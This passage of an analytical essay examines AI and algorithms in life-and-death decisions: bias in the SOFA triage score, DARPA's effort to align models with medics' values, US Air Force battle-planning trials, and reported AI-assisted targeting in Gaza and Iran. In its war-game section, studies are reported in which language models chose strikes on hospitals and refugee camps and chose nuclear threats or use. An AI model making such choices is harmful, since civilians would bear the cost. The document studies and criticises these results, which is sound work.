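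Two studies of patients with COVID-19 are consistent with this. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* covered 2,320 people in five hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. The 617 Black patients had greater odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more, which would keep them out of the top band, but the 645 Hispanic patients did not. This alone does not prove that the score was biased, because the Black patients might have been more ill. In *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, however, Black patients again had higher peak scores but did not differ significantly from White patients in admission to intensive care or in deaths. A non-significant difference at one health system is weak evidence, and the main evidence is Miller and colleagues' much larger study.

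Part of the cause may be creatinine, the blood measurement SOFA uses to score kidney function. It rises when the kidneys suddenly fail, but it is also high in people with chronic kidney disease, which is more common among Black Americans.

Shannon French, a military ethicist, would reject a score with this fault even if it made fewer mistakes than people do. In *War and Technology*, French argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number, and that it would be unethical to deploy triage software that consistently underestimated the survival chances of one race or gender. Defenders of scoring can reply that bedside doctors' estimates may be biased too, and that nobody has a record of 95,549 such estimates to check. Researchers could find SOFA's bias because everyone had applied the same written formula. That is a good reason to use a written rule, but it helps patients only if somebody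 corrects the rule once the fault is known.

Public plans can change under pressure. After a complaint to the federal health department, Pennsylvania revised its triage plan in April 2020 to remove criteria that automatically gave people with particular disabilities lower priority.

### How In the Moment copies a medic

DARPA announced its In the Moment programme in March 2022. It concerns urgent decisions on which trusted experts disagree and which, in the agency's view, have no right answer. Without right answers, engineers cannot test the software in the usual way, by comparing its answers with correct ones. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) proposes comparing the software with trusted people instead.

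The idea came from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies, so engineers check whether a computer's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. But the analogy to triage is weak, because an organ has a real edge and the experts' outlines are evidence of where it is. If ten medics would all treat their own unit first, their agreement might only show that they share a prejudice.

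The programme's contractors begin by measuring a medic's "attributes", meaning lasting tendencies in how he or she decides. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

- **Merit focus:** how far the medic gives priority according to who was morally responsible for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far the medic favours patients connected with his or her own unit.
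- **Personal safety:** how far the medic puts his or her own safety first during triage.
- **Search or stay:** whether the medic looks for more casualties or keeps treating the present ones.

In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) measured an attribute by giving each medic a series of short scenarios, each with a hard choice. They turned the answers into a curve that shows how often the medic leans each way, because a medic who usually tries to save the most people may not always do so. They estimated that an accurate profile needs 30 to 50 scenarios per person, but they used far fewer and filled the gaps with a statistical smoothing method.

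They then score the match between the medic's curve and the algorithm's with a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q / m)

Here *p* and *q* are the shares of the medic's and the algorithm's choices that fall on each option, and *m* is the average of the two. The result is 0 if the patterns are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In a simplified example, a medic chooses to save the most lives in 80% of scenarios. An algorithm that does so in 60% has a divergence of about 0.03 from her, and one that does so in 20% has about 0.28. The formula treats every tendency alike, so it would give the same 0.03 if the choice were between treating the medic's friends and treating strangers.

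In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe a simple method for tuning the algorithm. They wrote instructions that explain an attribute, such as fairness or risk aversion, and tell a language model to show a high or low level of it. They ran the model five times with instructions for the level they wanted and five times with instructions for the opposite level. Each answer in the first set counted as a vote for the option it chose, each answer in the second set counted as a vote against, and they selected the option with the highest total.

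They tested this on 62 triage scenarios. Without tuning, their best model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, picked the option that fitted the target in about half of cases. With tuning, it did so in 83% of cases for high levels of an attribute and 86% for low ones. Another model, Falcon, barely improved overall. These models are now old and small, but McVay and colleagues report that tuning also works with later ones. The percentages measure how often a model's choice matched the target, not whether the choice was right. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also labelled which option expressed which attribute, but they did not label any option as correct.

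### One kit, two medics

Suppose an enemy fighter attacks an aid post and a soldier stops him. Both are bleeding, and the only medic has one kit for controlling it. The figures are invented:

| Casualty | Chance of surviving with the kit | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy fighter, wounded in the thigh | 80% | 30% |
| Soldier, wounded in the arm | 95% | 75% |

The expected number of survivors is 1.55 if the fighter gets the kit (0.80 + 0.75) and 1.25 if the soldier gets it.

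*Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, from the contractor Kitware, describes a newer method in which a language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and simple arithmetic then picks the option closest to a target. Suppose the attribute is merit focus, on a scale from 0 to 1. Medic Reyes thinks blame has no place in triage, and her target is 0.1. Medic Novak thinks a man who attacks an aid post should wait behind his victims, and his target is 0.9. If the model rates treating the fighter at 0.2 and treating the soldier at 0.8, Reyes's target is 0.1 from the first rating and 0.7 from the second, so her algorithm picks the fighter. The distances are reversed for Novak, so his algorithm picks the soldier.

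Each algorithm is exactly 0.1 away from its medic, so both have the same alignment score, even though one of them results in an average of 0.3 additional deaths each time the situation arises.

Real language models switch in the same way. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), a model initially chose to treat a thief because he was more badly hurt than the person who had tried to stop him. When the researchers set it to a high level of "moral desert", it treated the other person first and cited his greater moral merit.

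A model's explanations do not provide a check on its values either. Hu and colleagues gave their model a case in which an ambulance has room for one patient. A robber is already aboard, and the clerk he shot is in equally serious condition. Tuned to continue treating current patients, the model kept the robber aboard and wrote that it would be inappropriate to judge whether a patient deserved care. Under their voting method, the system randomly picks one of the explanations given for the winning answer. A medic may find that explanation persuasive, but it is a poor guide to why the system chose as it did.

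### Would medics hand over the decision?

Turek (2024) explains in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that DARPA uses "trust" to mean willingness to delegate difficult decisions. The original plan was to show triage professionals sets of decisions without saying who had made them. Some would come from an algorithm aligned with a trusted person, some from a baseline algorithm with no information about that person's attributes, and some from a human professional. The participants would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

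In an early study, Cohn and colleagues tested 32 military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics and found no significant link between alignment and trust. They blamed this partly on having only about 12 scenarios for each attribute. In their next study, participants put more trust in algorithms that matched them on how far to prioritise the number of lives saved, but not on how far to prioritise the patients' later quality of life. The researchers then changed how they scored the attributes and reanalysed the same data, and the link appeared for both. The new scoring may well be better, but they adopted it after the old scoring had failed to show a link for quality of life, so a new study is needed to confirm that link.

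McVay and colleagues report the clearest success. They recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Each participant rated decisions from aligned, baseline and misaligned algorithms. When participants had to choose between the aligned and baseline algorithms, they picked the aligned one 85% of the time, the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase.

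Alignment was only weakly correlated with trust itself (0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. The 85% also comes from a forced choice between two algorithms, so a medic who would hand a casualty to neither still had to pick one. McVay and colleagues give no figures for the human professional whom DARPA had planned to include, so their results cannot show whether medics would prefer an aligned algorithm to a colleague.

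People without medical training react similarly. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested 263 of them, most recruited through Reddit. Participants had 1.87 times the odds of giving a higher trust rating when the software had made the same choice as they had (p = 0.02). Leaving out the software's explanation seemed to lower trust, but that result could easily be chance (p = 0.10). The data also did not support the researchers' suggestion that explanations work best on people who already agree with the software.

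Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants that some of the decision-makers were software. In October 2025, British and American researchers ran a similar trial with British military medics, who learned only afterwards that the "medic" was an AI. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, described the trial in March 2026 in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* but gave no results. Concealing the AI keeps people's feelings about machines from distorting the comparison, but medics in the field would know that they were using one. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans for life-and-death decisions and another in which they were more willing to delegate to an AI.

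All these results come from simulations, in which nobody could die because a participant trusted the wrong algorithm.

### Does a good match make the choice right?

The programme's supporters have a serious case. Smith and colleagues point to the 2017 shooting in Las Vegas, after which a small team at one hospital had to sort more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. If experts disagree and somebody must act at once, that person will apply their own values to the casualties anyway. DARPA says that combat conditions and commanders' aims change too quickly for one fixed set of values. Dstl expects that medics who are more willing to delegate could treat larger groups sooner.

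But making medics more willing to delegate is only good if the software is trustworthy. Novak will trust the algorithm that treats the soldier first because it agrees with him, and he would trust it just as much if he were wrong. If the algorithm makes the same mistakes he does, he also loses the disagreement that might have made him reconsider. Aligning algorithms with the medics who use them could therefore worsen automation bias.

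Shared values are also not enough. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that anyone deciding whether to delegate must weigh them against the accuracy of the machine's beliefs and the actions it can take. An algorithm that shared Reyes's values exactly but misjudged which man was bleeding faster could do more harm than one with slightly different values but reliable readings. To trust a machine with every possible problem, people would need near-perfect agreement with its values and complete confidence in its beliefs, which the paper says they can rarely have.

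How much of this matters depends on whether a person can still intervene. Smith and colleagues quote the programme's aim of building algorithms for "human-off-the-loop decision-making", or full delegation. In *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), DARPA expects the research to support both full automation and systems that people can override. With 200 casualties and a handful of staff, an override might often exist in name only, like the trauma team's ten-second veto.

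French also doubts that triage software would spare medics much distress, as the ventilator committees were partly meant to do for doctors. A medic who disagreed with the machine might spend years wondering whether she should have overridden it. The committees at least took the decision away from the doctor, whereas a medic who can override the software still shares in the decision.

### The casualties' consent

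Nobody asked the fighter or the soldier whether they wanted Reyes's values or Novak's. This may seem an unfair complaint about software, since wounded people never choose their medic. If every medic used an algorithm tuned to their own profile, casualties would face much the same mixture of values as they do now.

The complaint becomes much stronger when many people use one profile. Dstl describes using an experienced medic's principles to guide other practitioners. Suppose that 20 of an army's 100 medics would always treat enemy casualties last. An enemy casualty has a one-in-five chance of meeting such a medic. If the army bases everyone's software on the profile of one of those 20, the software will rank every enemy casualty last. Choosing whose profile to use therefore sets policy, and a private personality test is a strange way to do that. The ventilator plans had serious faults, but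 people could read them and complain.

A rule already exists for some attributes. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects wounded soldiers on both sides and allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of their treatment. Under that rule, Novak is wrong about the kit, and so is any algorithm that matches his judgment. There may still be a right answer about merit and affiliation even if experts disagree in practice. The Convention is also about as close to consent as an enemy casualty can get, because governments agreed to it before anyone knew which soldiers would need its protection.

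Measuring such preferences does not mean that DARPA intends to use them in the field. Cohn and colleagues warn that personalised software could amplify a medic's biases, for example by giving people with severe disabilities lower priority because the medic expects them to have a poorer quality of life. They want official medical doctrine to set limits that no profile can override. This proposal is the best available defence of the programme, and it moves the main ethical decision from the medic's profile to the doctrine.

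Within those limits, copying a medic makes most sense for attributes such as "search or stay". A medic who stays with one patient and a medic who goes to look for others may both be trying to save as many people as possible, and differ only in what they expect to find. An army could explain that choice to its soldiers before they deploy, and most would have little reason to object, since none of them knows whether he will be the patient being treated or the one not yet found. Merit and affiliation are different because the people they would disadvantage can often tell in advance.

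## Software that writes battle plans: the US Air Force trials of 2025

An air battle management crew directs military aircraft in combat. Its members sit at radar screens, on the ground or aboard a large aircraft, and track friendly, hostile and unidentified contacts. If an enemy missile launcher appears, they work out which aircraft and weapon could reach it in time, and what support that aircraft would need, such as a tanker to refuel it or a jammer to interfere with enemy radar. They then draw up one or more courses of action, plans that set out who does what, when and with what, for a commander to choose from.

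In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials in Las Vegas of software that does parts of this job. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force mostly measured how fast the software produced plans and how many would work, whereas DARPA's researchers had asked whether software's decisions matched a medic's values.

### Three trials in one year

The first trial, in April, tested tools for deciding which actions towards something on the screen, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, are "possible, permissible, and desirable". Four companies and one military team built the tools. Crews fought a simulated battle unaided and then a similar one with the tools. The official account, Henley (2025), *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, quotes the colonel in charge as saying that errors were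 on a par with human ones. Because crews always used the tools second, practice may explain some of the improvement with the tools, though hardly all of it.

In the second trial, held in the summer, six companies and a military team built tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour.

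The third trial, in September, required whole courses of action. Seven teams took part again, and British and Canadian operators joined the American crews. The results come from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the trials, as quoted by Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

| Trial | Task | Crews alone | With software, or software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide what actions are open | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions |
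| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3 | Write a course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |

The figures in the DASH 2 row come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on Ohlund's team, who gave them to reporters that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) also reports his warning that not all of the machine's plans were viable.

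Claude told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the software might, for example, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. Such a plan looks complete because the aircraft, the weapon and the target all exist and the timing may be right. A reviewer has to know how the weapon finds its target and whether the sky will be cloudy when it arrives in order to reject the plan.

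The tools were about as accurate as the crews, but they generated 30 times as many options, and so about 30 times as many bad ones. The Department of War adds that changing a single algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Programmers can fix such a fault permanently, but this one spoiled at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations. Ten plans from the same program can all be wrong for the same reason, so a crew can infer very little from their agreement.

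### What the 97% leaves out

The Air Force judged which plans in the third trial were viable. It has not published the problems, the plans or the scoring rules, and no outside group has published an assessment. The public accounts don't specify whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

The 97% figure is for the best tool, while the 48% figure is for the crews in general. The best crew may have done much better than 48%, and the weaker tools much worse than 97%. It would be fairer to compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

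Ohlund acknowledged other caveats to Breaking Defense for *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. His team had deliberately put the crews under stress and given them problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including tables of missile and jammer statistics, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure and the software did not. But the company behind the best tool had first reformatted all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Nobody seems to have done the equivalent for the crews, and a well-designed reference card might have narrowed the gap.

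Weather is a more serious omission. The simulation could not fully include it, so people announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Claude's example of a bad plan from the second trial was one that didn't account for cloud. The 97% figure therefore doesn't show that the later tools had fixed this problem.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. She may not have used the best tool, or "viable" may not mean ready to fly.

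Still, the gap between 97% and 48% is large, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it entirely. If it held in war, a crew that picked one of the best tool's plans blindly would choose an unworkable one about 3 times in 100, compared with 52 times in 100 for a plan of its own. Pilots who had to fly the plan would have good reason to want the software. But Ohlund himself said that none of the tools was ready for use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can carry out.

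### Fifty minutes to read one answer

The Air Force says that people will keep the final decision, but they would have many options to review. In one hour, the software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or 300 per problem. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem and nearly 17 hours for all 20. Five reviewers could split the work and finish a problem in ten minutes, but ten seconds is too short to compare a weapon's sensor with a weather forecast. At one minute per solution, five reviewers would need an hour for each problem.

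Presumably nobody intends to read all 300 options. The software, or a second program, would rank them and show the crew perhaps three. The crew could check three properly, which is better than skimming 300, but the other 297 options would already have been eliminated without anyone seeing them. Choosing among three is still a decision, though a much smaller one than "the human decides" suggests.

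Ohlund describes something close to this in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*. He uses "in the loop" for a human who helps to create the decision. With a human "on the loop", the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes "some final decisions". In the terms used for the trauma team, this is still advice as long as nothing happens without a person's approval, although the software has mostly settled the question by then.

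A crew can use the time that software saves to check the machine's plans or to handle more targets. In the second trial, people took about 16 minutes to write three plans. If they had taken the machine's ten plans and used the rest of the 16 minutes to check them, they would have had about 95 seconds for each. If they had checked only one, they would have had almost the whole 16 minutes, and the result might have been safer than any plan they could have written themselves.

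The trials of 2026 suggest that the Air Force wants at least some of the second. In May it ran a larger experiment that joined the three functions from 2025 into a single chain, with each company's tool passing its results to the next. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team completed five or six tasks with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before. That is about ten minutes per task, far longer than a ten-second veto, but the figure is one officer's impression. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still going on (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

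Chaining tools together also compounds their errors. If each tool is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, three tools in a row give a correct result 91% of the time, and 13 in a row only 67%. The real figures could be better, since a later tool or a person might catch an earlier mistake. But a person who sees only the final result will have trouble finding a mistake made at the start.

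The Air Force had completed another DASH trial by September, according to *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026). This time the rules of engagement changed during the scenario, and the crew faced problems with no perfect answer. These conditions test judgement better than counting plans does. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no performance figures.

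### Language models and civilian targets

Some newer military planning tools use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. One is Thunderforge, a Pentagon project meant to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wars. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines which targets such models choose.

Drinkall simulated an air war among six invented nations, with one language model playing all six. On each of 14 turns, every nation chose three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to airstrikes. The list had five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge or a power plant, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models.

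| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

With six nations, 14 turns and three actions a turn, each simulation contained up to 252 choices. Picking at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so all three models avoided civilian targets most of the time. But the law of war forbids any deliberate attack on a civilian target, such as a hospital, even by an officer who has refused to carry out many others.

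Drinkall also assigned each type of dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks on that type. The toll was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that behaves well in a short test may behave worse in a long crisis.

The experiment's design probably raised the numbers because, as Drinkall acknowledges, half of the available actions were strikes. No human players faced the same choices for comparison. The differences between models are more informative, because all three chose from the same list of actions. LLaMA was clearly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini to strike a civilian target at least once in a simulation, and it clearly made more such strikes than Gemini. But 30 simulations per model were too few to separate GPT-4o from Gemini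 on either measure.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games and could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. No model gave way or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

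The effect of deadlines matters most for urgent decisions. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when time was running out. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. These percentages are based on very few games, since Payne's results imply that GPT-5.2 played four without a deadline and eight with one. The deadlines existed only in the scenario the models were given and did not reduce their computing time. A deadline can therefore change a model's advice even when the model has just as long to compute, and testing a planning tool only on problems without deadlines could miss this.

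*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test on a much larger scale. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 questions. Eight models answered each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model advised a nuclear-armed state and had to choose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

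The models chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and these were mostly threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons in 1.9% of its answers and not to escalate at all in 58%, both the highest rates of any model. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when extra sentences described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

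The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that lets a model's answers vary. A stricter setting would probably make the answers agree more often without making them any better. A crew in a hurry will ask once, see one confident recommendation, and have no sign that asking again might have produced a different one.

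### From a simulated choice to a real one

These experiments show that a model can recommend something terrible, but they don't show how often one would do so in a real headquarters. The models had to choose from fixed lists and often played a head of state, whereas a planning tool would work for officers who set its task and limits. A military version may have had extra training, and newer models have replaced several of those tested.

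Human war games have the same weakness, since people also behave differently when nobody can die, but they still allow a like-for-like comparison between people and models. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China war game in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts and changed their responses when the scenario changed slightly. Payne argues that simulations with models are useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

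In all of these studies, despite their different designs, different models make different choices when given the same situation. An army that picks a model for its planning software is therefore also picking a tendency to escalate or hold back, whether or not it has measured that tendency. The developers of ACAS X could check their simulations against nine months of real flights. Nobody can do that for a nuclear crisis. For airstrikes, the equivalent would be a careful record of what the software proposed, what officers approved and who died.

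### Who writes the menu

A plan can be viable and tactically valid but still unlawful or wrong. According to Ohlund, the tools in the third trial accounted for risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and their routes. The first trial's task did include judging whether an action was permissible, but the Air Force has not published one of the most useful figures, the number of workable plans that the rules forbade.

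Suppose that software writes 300 plans for destroying a missile launcher parked in a village and shows an officer the top three. It ranks them by the chance of success. All the figures are invented:

| Plan | Rank | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now from the north | 1 | 95% | 12 |
| Strike now from the east | 2 | 94% | 12 |
| Strike now with two aircraft | 3 | 93% | 11 |
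| Wait until the launcher leaves the village | 41 | 87% | 1 |

The officer can study the first three plans for an hour and find no tactical fault in them. But the law of war also requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and whether 12 deaths are acceptable depends partly on whether there was another way. The officer never learns that there was, so she might approve a strike that she would have refused if she had seen the forty-first plan.

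Adding civilian deaths to the ranking helps, but somebody has to decide how much each death counts. If the programmers subtract half a point for each expected death, the three immediate strikes score 89, 88 and 87.5, and waiting scores 86.5. If they subtract a full point, waiting scores 86 and beats all three. Choosing the penalties in ACAS X involves the same kind of value judgement, but here the people whose lives are being weighed are not aboard the aircraft, and no regulator represents them on the committee.

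The Air Force can reasonably reply that human staffs have always decided which options a commander sees, and that a tired crew might never have thought of waiting. Ohlund compares the software to a good staff officer who packages the options for a general, so that the right commander gets "the highest quality menu of decisions". But a general can ask a staff officer what she left out and why, and can hold her accountable for the answer. A rule that AI may only generate options, while people choose, would still leave a large part of the decision with the software, because it would determine which options people see.

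One advantage of software over a staff officer is that it can keep every plan it rejects. Designers could have it always show the plan with the fewest expected civilian deaths beside the one with the best chance of success. An officer with two minutes left could then at least compare the expected civilian deaths under each.

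## Target lists made with AI: Gaza and the school at Minab

The battles in the Air Force trials were simulated, but Israel and the United States have used software to help draw up target lists in real wars. Israeli intelligence officers said that a program used in Gaza marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that staff often spent about 20 seconds checking each one. In Iran, American missiles destroyed a primary school after planners prepared the target list with an AI-enabled system called Maven. People approved the strikes in both cases, so the software's role was formally advisory.

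### What six officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. It describes a system of that name that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's main evidence was the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that the army relied on Lavender almost completely in the first weeks of the war, and that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes.

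The list was so long partly because the army had changed its policy. Fortune (2024) reports that the army had previously limited such strikes to senior operatives, whereas Lavender also marked the lowest ranks. Intelligence staff can investigate a few dozen commanders one at a time, but they would struggle to do the same for tens of thousands of ordinary members within weeks. Abraham also found a 2021 book, published under a pen name, that proposed a machine to generate thousands of potential targets during a war. He identified its author as the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit.

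In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, the officers said they had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male.

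That check could catch only one kind of mistake, which was marking a woman as a target. Suppose Lavender wrongly marked 1,000 people, of whom 50 were women. The check would remove the 50 women and leave the 950 men on the list. More time would not have helped unless the officer asked a different question, such as what evidence connected the man to Hamas.

A second program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list so that the army could strike when they were at home at night with their families, according to Democracy Now!, which interviewed Abraham. Such a strike endangers the target's family whether or not Lavender had identified him correctly.

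### What an error rate of 10% would mean

In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover gives Lavender's reported error rate as 10%. According to Ynetnews, the figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and concluded that the system was 90% accurate. The army then approved it for extensive use.

A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked were not militants. This assumes that the rate is the share of marked people who were not militants, and that the sample was typical of the whole list. The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from a sample: if the unit had checked 300 names (a hypothetical figure), the true error rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 14%, or roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

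The 3,700 is not a death toll. Nover reports strikes on "thousands" of Lavender's targets, which could be far fewer than 37,000, and some of those targeted may have survived. The figure also leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on somebody else, so even a perfectly accurate list could have led to many civilian deaths.

The error rate also depends on who counts as a militant. A man might have carried a message for his cousin in Hamas once, years ago. If the people checking the sample counted him as a member, the system would look more accurate, but he would be in just as much danger.

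For hospital software, 90% would be an excellent result. Only 13% of the patients flagged by Epic's newer sepsis model in Michigan had sepsis, and checking them was still worthwhile because a false alert takes only a few minutes of a nurse's time. An officer who accepts a false mark, however, may kill a man and his children.

Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts working ten hours a day would finish the quick check in less than half a day and the longer one in about 12 days. Twelve days is a long time at the start of a war, but a man asleep at home usually poses no immediate threat, so the decision is less urgent than the one the Vincennes crew faced with an aircraft minutes away.

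### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of people the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definition, and to assess the expected harm to civilians separately for every strike. The IDF also rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

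The IDF's account of its rules is partly compatible with the officers' account of what they did, because an army can require an independent check and still have staff who finish it in 20 seconds. In its statement, the IDF did not specify how long the checks took or give an error rate.

The accounts conflict over whether the software, Lavender, predicted who was a militant. The IDF's description of it as a database does not settle this, because staff can search a database for everyone who shares certain traits with known militants and treat the results as suspects. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the international-law website Opinio Juris, contrasts the IDF's description with that of critics who call Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine".

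In September, Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that Lavender and three other tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. It drew on official statements, media reports, interviews and material that the Israeli military had published, including personal data about Gaza's residents that the military had apparently put online by mistake. One of the other tools monitored the evacuation of civilians by estimating phone locations from cell towers. This evidence supports the claim that the tools were unreliable, but it cannot confirm the figures of 20 seconds or 10%.

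Those two figures look better supported than they are because they appear in dozens of news reports. According to Fortune, +972 shared its accounts with The Guardian, so the two outlets did not have separate evidence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. It still judges that the army used AI in Gaza more for speed than for accuracy. That is a fair reading of the evidence, though a court would want records of how long officers spent on each name.

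### How a school stayed on the target list

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its report. Much of the public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials involved in the investigation, who spoke to Bloomberg. In their account, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, they described a series of smaller failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

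The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), relaying a New York Times article, says that the school was given a separate entrance and a barrier between it and the compound in 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the building work was complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

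According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

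That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter updates by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found "long-standing deficiencies" in the database. A more automated replacement is years behind schedule.

Updating a target list takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. Nobody could have done the same for Iran in the last week of February.

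### A thousand targets in one day

The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners were looking for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, was a high priority, and the database still listed the school as a Guard facility.

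The planners worked with Maven, a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to speed up targeting with computer vision (software that recognises objects in images). The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* describes how Maven searches satellite pictures, video and radar for possible targets. Google was the first main partner but left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, an American data-analysis company, replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines more than 150 sources of data and helps staff take a target from proposal to strike.

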